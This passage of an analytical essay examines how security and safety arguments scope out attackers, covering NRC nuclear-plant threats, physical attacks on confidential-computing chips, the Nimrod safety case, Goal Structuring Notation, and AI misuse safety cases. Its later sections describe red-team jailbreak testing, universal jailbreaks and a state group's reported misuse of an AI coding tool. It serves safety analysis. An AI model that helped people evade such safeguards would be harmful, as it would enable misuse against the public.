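The mock attackers normally stayed within the design basis threat, so the inspections usually tested only the attacks that the company had a duty to defend against. The NRC had recently approved stronger mock attackers, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly won their first two exercises. Homeland Security had completed reviews at 14 of the 65 sites by December 2005. GAO warned that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks resembling the design basis threat, which made coordination with the government "imperative". The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) still describes the NRC as setting security requirements within site boundaries.

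The NRC lists the measures the government had taken against attacks by aircraft: stronger cockpit doors, more air marshals, better passenger screening and an official notice "strongly advising" pilots to avoid the airspace near power plants. Most of these measures protect the whole country, and the notice is only advice. The NRC's explanation for leaving aircraft to the government names the responsible agencies but, unlike the storage rule for Top Secret papers, doesn't say how quickly anyone must respond.

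Outside help can also bring in an attacker whom the plant did not screen. One commenter asked the NRC to treat police and National Guard members as possible insiders. The NRC refused because it has no authority over them and they do not work for the plant. It relied on their own organisations to vet them, and said that an infiltrator among them would count as an external attacker. The plant's guards must therefore prepare for such an attacker.

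### New reactors and drones

The exclusion that began with Cuba now also covers reactors licensed under Part 53, a separate set of NRC licensing rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts*, in force by May 2026, repeats the 1967 rule's wording about enemies of the United States. The 1967 rule mentions only companies applying for a licence or an amendment to one, while the Part 53 version also names existing licensees and applicants for certifications and design approvals. A designer can therefore rely on the state's protection before anyone has chosen a site, when a reviewer can't yet ask which forces are close enough to help.

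As of 16 July 2026, the public design basis threat mentions land vehicles, boats and cyber attacks but not aircraft or drones. The NRC's 2007 reasons for leaving out airliners do not apply well to small drones. An attacker can carry a small drone in a rucksack, so the NRC might count it as "hand-carried equipment", which guards must already defend against. Or it might treat the drone as an attack from the air and leave it to the government, perhaps because the law limits what private guards may do to aircraft. The agency could also have covered drones in its protected documents, which it can update without changing the public text as long as the updates stay within that text's scope. People living near a plant can learn from the NRC's published explanation that stopping an airliner is the government's job, but they cannot tell from the wording of the rule whose job it is to stop a drone.

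## Confidential computing and the attacker with physical access

The makers of cloud processors rely on the cloud company to stop attackers who have physical access, although many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust that company. The NRC similarly relies on the government to stop an attack by airliner, but a nuclear plant's neighbours have no particular reason to suspect the government.

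A hospital that rents computing power from a cloud company can encrypt its records on disk and while they cross a network. But a processor normally needs the records in readable form to work on them, so anyone who controls the server's software can copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt data whenever it leaves the chip for memory, using a key that no software on the server can read. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed report that lets the hospital check that its own program is running on a genuine, up-to-date chip. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines the field in *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* as "the protection of data in use" inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps data secret and keeps both data and code unaltered.

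Intel's SGX protects part of a program, and its TDX protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing covers the graphics chips that run AI models.

### Where the makers state the limit

In its white paper introducing SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) explains that customers may want to secure their work "from the cloud administrator". For earlier versions, AMD had assumed that the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) was "benign but vulnerable". For SEV-SNP, it assumes that the hypervisor, the other software on the server and every attached device are malicious and may be conspiring. The threat model therefore includes an operator who attacks through software or devices, but not one who physically tampers with the server.

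AMD discusses the attacker with physical access three pages after the introduction. It claims protection against some physical attacks, such as removing the memory chips and analysing them elsewhere. It excludes attacks on the integrity of memory while the server is running, because they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". It does not mention an attacker who only reads the encrypted data as it travels to memory. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, recommends the product for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", but then lists physical protection only against "offline" attacks.

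Intel's engineers were more open about what they had given up. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, describe how Intel moved SGX from PCs to servers. Cloud companies, they write, would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". But the PC version had a mechanism for detecting tampering that used up memory and slowed programs down, so Intel left it out of the server version. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, a summary of one of the later attacks, the aim was to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Johnson and colleagues set out the result in a table, which includes these rows on physical attackers:

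| Protection against a physical attacker | SGX on PCs | SGX on servers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Yes, with an asterisk |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No |
| Detecting old data put back in place of new | Yes | No |

The asterisked note limits the secrecy claim to attackers who see the encrypted data only once, and not while the system is changing it. A running server changes its data constantly, so the note excludes any attacker who can watch the encrypted data while the server runs.

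A reviewer can learn from this paper what Intel excluded and why, but a software developer could easily miss the exclusion. Intel kept the SGX name and deliberately left the programming interface unchanged so that the same application would work on both PCs and servers. A developer could therefore move a program from a PC to a server and lose most of its physical protection without changing any code. In November 2021, an Intel blog post promoted the type of memory encryption used on servers as helping to "provide defense against physical attacks or memory theft". That is true of a stolen memory module, but a reader would need the asterisk to learn the limits of that protection.

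### What researchers broke in 2025

In September and October 2025, academic teams published three attacks that require access to the server's hardware.

| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Lübeck | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Secrecy of protected data and, on AMD, its integrity |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of protected data, including a key that signs attestations |
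| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's attestation checks | Under $1,000 | The same, on servers with newer memory |

KU Leuven said that Battering RAM leaves no trace and named data-centre maintenance staff and governments conducting large-scale surveillance as groups who might use it. The WireTap team extracted the signing key in 45 minutes or less, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, so a customer could still hope that newer machines were safe.

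In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server that the attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign false attestations for unprotected programs. They also ran an AI chat program unprotected while it passed Nvidia's checks. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy.

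These demonstrations show what an attack costs but not how often attacks occur. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the attacker in TEE.fail must also compromise the server's operating system. That would be a serious obstacle for a burglar but not for the cloud company, which already runs the operating system and has physical access to the server.

### How the makers replied

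In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, which it considered "outside the scope of the published threat model". It took the same position on TEE.fail a month later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel had already called WireTap out of scope, as The Hacker News reported in *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025), and it wrote in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change its position.

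Intel's answer matches its earlier documents, since the 2021 note excludes an attacker who can watch data change. AMD's white paper has a table with two rows for physical attacks, one for analysing memory offline and one for corrupting it while the machine runs. AMD's answer to Battering RAM is consistent with that table, because the attack interferes with the memory of a running server. AMD's answer to TEE.fail is weaker. AMD wrote that "physical vector attacks" are out of scope and cited the same table, but TEE.fail reads the memory traffic of a running machine, which fits neither row. A careful reader might have guessed that AMD meant to exclude this too, but AMD said so only after the attack had been demonstrated.

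The researchers also weakened AMD's stated grounds for excluding physical attacks. An attacker still needs local access, but equipment costing €50 is hard to describe as "a significant level of [...] resources". AMD did not return to cost in either reply. The researchers could report a flaw and receive credit through the normal disclosure process, but that process gave AMD no reason to reconsider the exclusion that their evidence called into question.

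Intel changed its wording in a technical paper issued the month after TEE.fail (Intel, 2025). It now lists protection of data secrecy against a physical attacker as "Partial", where Johnson and colleagues had put "Yes" with an asterisk. The revised edition of April 2026 (Intel, 2026) keeps the same table but adds a glossary entry for TDX, which describes virtual machines protected "from the hypervisor, host OS, and cloud administrator". The main claim and the exclusion that undercuts it are now twelve pages apart in the same document.

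AMD has released fixes for some attacks that its threat model excludes. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which AMD published in August 2026, covers a different attack that needs physical access. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but had released updates against it between November 2025 and April 2026 as "defense-in-depth". AMD and Intel had also issued software fixes after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the team behind Battering RAM. KU Leuven attributes Battering RAM to the design of the hardware, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The makers seem to fix what they can in software and rely on the threat model to exclude the rest. That is a defensible use of engineering effort, but it means that "out of scope" partly reflects what the makers can feasibly fix, and not just which attackers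 customers face.

Not every failure requires physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an older line of AMD server processors, so AMD's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover that attack.

### What customers had been led to believe

The makers say that they published the limits and that the researchers' attacks fall outside them. This is accurate, apart from the gap in AMD's table. But the promise reached more people than the limits did. KU Leuven describes these technologies as designed to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself" and concludes that the promise does not fully hold up. Schneier on Security says more bluntly that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to withstand.

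Companies that build on the processors have claimed more protection than the makers do. Morphisms' *AMD SEV-SNP*, one vendor's product documentation, describes AMD's technology as protecting "against physical system access", without any of AMD's qualifications. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found more than a dozen organisations giving confusing, misleading or false assurances. He also reported that the chipmakers promote the technology for servers at remote sites, which may have much weaker physical security than a data centre. The makers' own assumption about physical access is least likely to hold at such sites.

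The large cloud companies had a commercial reason to repeat the simple version. By 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all presenting confidential computing as a way to protect AI work, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Johnson and colleagues' phrase "you don't have to trust us" is an account from Intel of what such companies wanted to tell customers, so it is weaker evidence of what any of them promised.

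Even specialists have simplified the protection that confidential computing offers. The abstract of Wilke's doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025), introduces TEEs as a form of isolation that "even locks out the infrastructure operator", with memory encryption preventing physical attacks. Wilke was later one of the researchers who reported Battering RAM to AMD. An introductory sentence in an abstract is not a threat model, but a hospital's purchasing department could hardly be expected to describe the technology more precisely than an expert did.

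### Who has to guard the server

Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, and they advise users to check that they trust their cloud company. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by urging customers to ensure that their devices were physically protected. A company that buys a router can follow similar advice by keeping it in a locked cupboard. A cloud customer does not own the building and usually cannot inspect it, so it must rely on the operator to protect the hardware.

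This leaves the customer with less than the headline promised, though still with something useful:

| Whom the customer distrusts | Whether the makers claim protection |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Yes |
| A hacker who has taken over the cloud company's software | Yes |
| An administrator working remotely | Yes |
| A technician who can open a running server | No, or only in part |
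| The cloud company itself, or a government acting through it | Only if it does not touch the hardware |

A hospital worried about hackers and careless administrators can reasonably buy the product, because far fewer people can open a server than can log in to one. The product is much less useful to a customer who suspects the company itself. An AI developer that keeps its model weights on rented servers also has to count the technicians among its insiders.

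Stolen signing keys make the duty harder to meet. Suppose a criminal owns a genuine Intel server, extracts its key at home and sells the key to a dishonest remote administrator at a well-guarded cloud company. The administrator could then show the hospital a convincing attestation for an unprotected virtual machine. The makers claim to stop attackers like him, who never touch the hardware, but he succeeds because someone else had physical access to a different machine. Guards at the hospital's data centre cannot prevent this, so the hospital would also have to check which machine signed the attestation.

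The assumption fails most plainly in some blockchain networks, where anyone may contribute a server from any location if it presents a valid attestation. The operator may be a stranger at home who profits from reading the data. Chuang and colleagues attacked two such systems, BuilderNet and Secret. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month for users of the Ethereum blockchain. On Secret, a network then valued at $57 million, they obtained the single master key that protected everyone's contracts.

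Some of the work also falls to programmers. Intel suggests that software can vary sensitive data each time it writes it to memory, which better protects the data from someone watching but takes more storage. Developers can do this only if they know the encryption is limited, and they would have to rewrite existing programs.

Some networks have started to check the assumption instead of just stating it. Chuang and colleagues report that networks are moving towards proof that a server is in a secure cloud facility, and towards lists of individual processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines, on the grounds that waiting for robust hardware fixes "is not realistic as of 2026". These checks would expose a server in a stranger's home and make a stolen key less useful. But the customer must also trust whoever guards the room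 and whoever vouches for it, which in a commercial cloud may again be the operator.

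## The Nimrod safety case and the place of assumptions in safety case diagrams

AMD and Intel recorded their assumptions about physical access in white papers and technical notes that few cloud customers would read. Engineers who write safety cases have more formal places to record assumptions, including logs, registers and standard diagrams. These make assumptions easier to find, but the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 is a warning that a deadly hazard can be recorded in such a log and everyone can still sign off the safety case.

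### Logs, registers and conditions of use

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as fuel leaking near a hot pipe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of safety cases for AI, describes a hazard log as a tool for tracking the hazards an organisation has to deal with. The log may link to a system that assigns someone to reduce each risk.

An assumption register lists the argument's assumptions. A typical entry names someone who can confirm the assumption and gives a date for checking it again. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't prescribe a format for safety cases. But according to its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a safety case should identify the key assumptions that have to be carried forward into later stages of a plant's life.

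A condition of use requires the operator to keep an assumption true. If a safety case holds only while a tank stays below 60°C, for example, the operator has to keep it below that temperature. The standard site licence, as described in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, requires the operator to identify such limits. Inspectors look for assurance that the operator can trace each limit to something on the plant, such as an alarm setting. Nothing in the Windows 2000 documents linked the assumption about connected systems to a firewall in this way.

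Military projects sometimes go ahead before the safety information is complete, with "caveats" that limit how people may use the equipment. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the responsible official should ask how the people who need to know will hear about a caveat, how it will be enforced, whether it creates new hazards, and whether it could interact with other caveats. These questions are also worth asking about an excluded attacker, such as the technician who can open a cloud server.

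An assumption can be forgotten even after it has been written down. In one problem that inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation have met, the writer assumes early on that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire. Later sections present this as fact, although nobody has substantiated it. Inspectors also find claims that rely on outside services, with no reference to where the evidence might be.

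### An aircraft assumed to be "safe anyway"

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Haddon-Cave (2017) called the loss "a pure tech failure", with no enemy fire involved.

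Work on the aircraft's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The contractor BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. They shared this assumption without entering it in a register. If they had written it down, it would have been easy to challenge. Haddon-Cave traced the fire to design flaws introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, the last of which was the permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. When work on the safety case began, the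 fleet had flown in that form for about 12 years, not 30. Even if the fleet could expect one such fire every 20 years, it would have had a better than even chance of flying for 12 years without one.

BAE Systems listed the risk of fire from the duct in the hazard log as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The two percentages overlap, because H73 was in both groups.

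At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team, which had not read the reports carefully, then had to judge the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

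Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test that judgement directly, but it is well supported, because BAE Systems had already identified the hazard and needed only to assess it. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which would have made careful work harder in any format.

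H73 dropped out of consideration because the handover omitted its status, which was visible in the log. Nobody ever decided to exclude a fire at the duct from the safety case. The people with most reason to object had little chance to do so. According to extracts from the review reprinted by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it. Haddon-Cave also criticised auditors for checking the process instead of the substance. He cited a former railway inspector's evidence that auditors seldom ask whether a safety case is adequate and appropriate to the circumstances, and they would need to ask this to object to its scope.

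Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write shorter, more focused documents in-house and call them "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed and rejected the idea. Haddon-Cave's review did lead to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's purchasing arm. The authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still describes many safety cases as mere stores of evidence, with no coherent thread from the evidence to the claim.

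### Six shapes and two arrows

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to make that thread visible. GSN is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram, and by 2014 three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case that used it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main elements:

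| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system can tolerate the failure of any single component |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower claims support a higher one | Argue that engineers have eliminated every hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The fault analysis for one hazard |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that sets the scope or defines a term | All identified hazards |
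| Assumption | Oval marked A | An "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

An arrow with a solid head means "supported by". It can run from a claim to a strategy, a lower claim or a piece of evidence. An arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of" and connects a claim or strategy to a context element, an assumption or a justification.

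Context elements and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the claim they are attached to, so the writer does not have to repeat them lower down. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. Inheriting context and assumptions keeps diagrams readable, but it can leave a claim's limits out of its wording. The problem is worse in large safety cases, which writers split across pages. SCSC tells them to copy the element at the bottom of one page to the top of the next, but does not tell them to copy the context it has inherited. An engineer who receives only one page may see a claim that looks universal but holds only for attackers named several pages earlier.

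The rules also make an assertion look more finished than a claim. If a claim has no evidence yet, the writer marks it with a hollow diamond, which a reviewer can find by scanning the diagram. An assumption without evidence carries no such mark because it isn't supposed to have any. No solid arrow can lead from a context element or an assumption to evidence, so a reviewer who follows these arrows to check the evidence will never reach a context element or an assumption. In SCSC's own example, the argument that engineers have eliminated every hazard depends on an assumption, drawn as an oval, that they have found every credible one.

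These elements differ partly in how they are labelled. An SCSC document that translates GSN into a more formal model treats an assumption as an ordinary claim marked "assumed", and nothing about the statement itself prevents anyone from arguing for it. Kelly, the York researcher whose thesis supplied part of the standard, wrote in the slides *Safety Cases* (2011) that assumptions should be "presented explicitly and argued".

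### One exclusion drawn three ways

Suppose a company wants to release an AI coding assistant. Its top claim, G1, is that the release "does not create an unacceptable risk of serious cyber attacks". The company has run a trial in which amateurs and ordinary professional hackers tried to break into a practice network, half of them with the assistant's help. It has little evidence about large teams working for governments. It could leave those teams out in any of these ways:

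| Version | Element attached to the argument | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Context | C1, attached to G1 | "Cyber attacks" means attacks by people without state support |
| Assumption | A1, attached to G1 | State-supported groups would gain no significant uplift from the assistant |
| Sub-claim | G3, below G1, with its own evidence | State-supported groups would gain no significant uplift from the assistant |

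In the context version, C1 changes what G1 means. If a reviewer shows that a government team used the assistant to break into a hospital, the company can reply that this was not a "cyber attack" as C1 defines it. The reviewer cannot show that C1 is false, because it is a definition. The company could make the exclusion even harder to find by writing only "Threat model, version 2" in the box, since SCSC lets a context element refer to another document.

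The reviewer can still argue that C1 is unclear about a criminal whom a government pays occasionally. She can look for a lower claim that contradicts C1, which SCSC forbids. She can object that executives and journalists will quote G1 without its definition. But if she says that the company should have considered government teams, the diagram contains no reasoning for her to dispute and no claim that her evidence would overturn.

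The claims below G1 also inherit the exclusion. The company might claim there, on another page, that its monitoring team "detects cyber attacks within a day", and the team's manager could easily believe that this includes attacks by government hackers.

The assumption version gives a reason for leaving the government teams out, and that reason can be wrong. A reviewer could point to espionage campaigns like the one in which GTG-1002 built a system around Claude Code, and ask why such a group would build one if it gained nothing. If she proves that A1 is false, G1 is no longer supported, because the company asserted G1 only on condition that A1 was true. But she has to find the evidence herself, and much of it is secret. Until then, the company doesn't have to give her any evidence for A1.

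A company might instead write the assumption "Government agencies will stop state-supported groups". Adelard, which makes software for drawing safety cases, says an assumption can mark a matter for another party to settle. A reviewer could then ask which agency has accepted this obligation, but the notation does not require an answer.

In the sub-claim version, the company divides the argument by type of attacker. G2 covers people without state support and rests on the trial. G3 has the same wording as A1, but now the company has to support it. It might cite a second trial, in which 20 experienced security testers used their own tools for two weeks, with and without the assistant. That would give a reason to believe the company's claim that the assistant would make little difference to a government team, though the company still does not claim that its safeguards would stop one.

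A reviewer can now challenge the evidence, because twenty people working for two weeks are a poor substitute for the 100 people working for a year that RAND describes in a leading state operation. She can also challenge the inference, because the assistant might save a government team money even if it taught the team nothing new. If the company has no second trial, it has to mark G3 with a hollow diamond, which anyone reading the diagram can see. It can then gather better evidence or narrow G1 to "attacks by people without state support". Narrowing G1 would exclude state-supported attackers again, but the exclusion would now appear in the sentence that people will quote.

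This version is the most expensive because it requires trials with skilled attackers, and the results may be too sensitive to publish. A company that has to produce such results for every attacker it excludes may mention fewer attackers.

### Claim points and defeaters

The 2021 edition of GSN includes a partial remedy, the assurance claim point, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a mark showing that a statement of confidence accompanies a claim. A writer can also put one on the link to a context element. If the company marked the link between G1 and C1, it would have to argue somewhere that its definition of "cyber attacks" was suitable, and the reviewer would have some reasoning to dispute. But claim points are an optional extension and the writer decides where to put them, so a company that wanted to avoid questions about C1 could leave its link unmarked.

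Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, gives the reviewer more power through defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, or the step leading to it, might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to help with serious cyber attacks. If a defeater holds up, the claim it targets becomes "unsupported" or "false", depending on the type of defeater. If nobody can settle whether it holds up, that claim and every claim above it stay "unsupported".

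This moves the burden of proof from the reviewer to the company. If a reviewer adds "government teams may save months by using the assistant" as a defeater against G3, the company has to refute it, or the argument for release fails. The same defeater has no obvious target in C1, which is a definition. The reviewer would have to direct it at the decision to rely on G1, and get agreement that this decision was part of the argument.

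The company could also leave some doubts unresolved, because Assurance 2.0 lets people accept minor "residual doubts" after assessing the risk. Barrett and colleagues note that it does not appear to supply a method for that assessment. Assurance 2.0 sorts these doubts into ones about logic, about evidence, and about reasoning that is valid but unsound in the context of use. Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a further category, "contextual doubt", for outside factors that a developer cannot control. Government hackers would fit this category. It would give developers a place to record a doubt about scope, but would not oblige anyone to resolve it.

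Expressing confidence in numbers can even give writers a reason to use assumptions. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a seven-part fragment of the template required about 99.3% confidence in every part. An assumption that everyone takes as true adds no doubt to that calculation. If the writer turned it into an eighth claim and was 90% confident in it, the argument would be more honest, but confidence in its conclusion would fall to about 86%.

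Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely the template's own defeaters were to be valid. They prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts in 40 different roles and revise their estimates over several rounds. The estimates were above 60% for seven of the eight defeaters, including 73% for the concern that attackers' own datasets could undermine the evaluation. The averages varied little over ten repetitions, which is evidence that the procedure is repeatable. But the model's training data ended in October 2023 and gave it little basis for estimating what data attackers hold.

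### The 2025 checklist

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for the conclusion they want. They therefore recommend that a developer's own team search for defeaters first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then external reviewers. To help, they provide a checklist for cyber misuse that covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in the analysis and common biases.

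One entry, "Unknown Capabilities of Threat Actors", concerns whether the developer has accounted for attackers whose abilities are evolving, such as a sophisticated attacker who uses undisclosed AI tools to get around current safety assumptions. Another covers the variety of possible abusers, "including insiders, organized groups, or low-resource users". A third concerns whether key terms, such as "uplift", keep the same meaning throughout. Checking this could catch a claim about monitoring that had carried over a narrow definition of "cyber attacks" without stating it.

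The checklist would remind a writer who had forgotten about insiders, but it is less useful when a developer excludes an attacker deliberately. Its questions are about whether the developer has "considered" or "accounted for" an attacker, so a company can consider government teams, leave them out and truthfully tick the box. The table has no column for recording which attackers were left out, why, or who should deal with them. Haddon-Cave criticised people for treating the whole Nimrod safety case as a tick-box exercise. The checklist could be treated the same way, so its value depends heavily on whether outsiders see the answers.

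### Who decides which harms count

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety engineers always begin by setting the scope of the system and its surroundings and identifying the hazards. They say many AI safety cases start too late, with tests of a finished model, and say little about decisions made earlier in development. They also object that some writers exclude some harms by definition. For example, one influential 2024 framework counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known flaw in a model becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm and, if so, who decides.

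A threshold for harm can exclude attackers even if no one lists them as excluded. If "serious" in G1 meant thousands of deaths, the company could leave out a gang that shuts down one hospital for ransom, even though C1 would include the gang. A reviewer who checked only the list of attackers would miss the exclusion.

Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to decide how much risk to tolerate, and a named "risk owner" to accept the remaining risk. Objectors would then know whom to address, but naming an owner would not by itself ensure a good decision, since the Nimrod project team had the authority to accept H73 and used it badly.

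Their own sample diagram does not specify which attackers it assumes. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and one branch covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That branch groups its controls into development, deployment and post-deployment stages. A developer who followed the pattern would still have to decide whether those controls must stop a lone student or a state laboratory, and which shape in the diagram should record that decision.

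## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case against misuse

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, helped to write *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which specifies an attacker much closer to a lone student than to a state laboratory. The paper describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer can't argue that the assistant lacks this ability, so it has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk below a threshold.

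The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate AI classifiers block harmful requests and answers. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards, and updates its models every 24 hours to resist the latest ones. Clymer and colleagues do not specify the harm, and instead write "class X" for a broad category, such as cyber attacks, and "pathway Y" for a particular route to harm within it, such as writing a computer virus.

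### Measuring how hard the safeguards are to evade

The developer first hires a red team to try to evade the safeguards and measures how long this takes. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. Each member of the red team tries to get them answered, in any order and any wording, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This produces a curve for each person, relating the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

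The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban the team's members, but tells them when it would have and adds a time penalty to their results. To set the penalty, another red team tries to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that this team cannot use. The developer then combines all the curves and extends them into a single estimate.

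The accuracy of the estimate depends on how hard the red team tries. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for finding more risk, and paying members of the public only for requests they get fulfilled. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because a shareholder might profit if the tests went well and the assistant was released.

### The formula for risk

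Hours of evasion reduce risk only if they make people fail or give up. To estimate how often that happens, the developer uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It calculates the expected damage per year as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| R | Expected damage per year | The calculation |
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts per year | Threat experts |
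| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Threat experts |
| t | Time that an attacker invests in an attempt | |
| f(t) | How common it is for attackers to invest that much time | Threat experts |
| p(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after that much time | Threat experts, tests of the assistant's abilities and the red team's results |

The integral, which runs from zero upwards, is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, weighted by how long attackers are willing to continue. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, changing only p(t). The uplift is the second figure minus the first.

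The formula represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker would need 20 days to make 100 useful requests to an assistant without safeguards, and the red team's results suggest that jailbreaking it for those requests takes another 30 days. On day 50, the attacker has the same chance of success as he would have had on day 20 without safeguards, but many attackers will have given up by then.

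Because of a misprint, the paper's equation for the world without the assistant uses the chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant, though the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear. A developer who copied the equation would subtract too large a number, and almost any assistant would seem to reduce risk. The authors also define the variable *a* as the number of attempts at "PPP synthesis" without explaining the abbreviation. It probably refers to potential pandemic pathogens, since they mention pathogens again later, so the general template may have begun as an argument about biological weapons.

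### Testing after release

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. Many more people look for jailbreaks after a release than before it, so the developer has to keep its estimate up to date. The red team keeps working after the release, and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks as real attackers would. If the developer predicts from an evaluation that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

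Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month response time as arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation. In the simulation, attackers start their attempts at random times. On a chosen date, someone releases a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the safeguards for most questions in a domain. The assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. With the example settings, the annual risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

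This result depends on attackers being slow. The authors acknowledge that a month would be too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. It would also be too long if an experienced team could finish in three weeks. The sudden failure they simulate is realistic, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

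### Where the argument limits its attackers

Clymer and colleagues set the main limits in a table of vocabulary. They define a novice as a "lone wolf", an individual with "little to no experience" in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. They define a misuse attempt as a scenario in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

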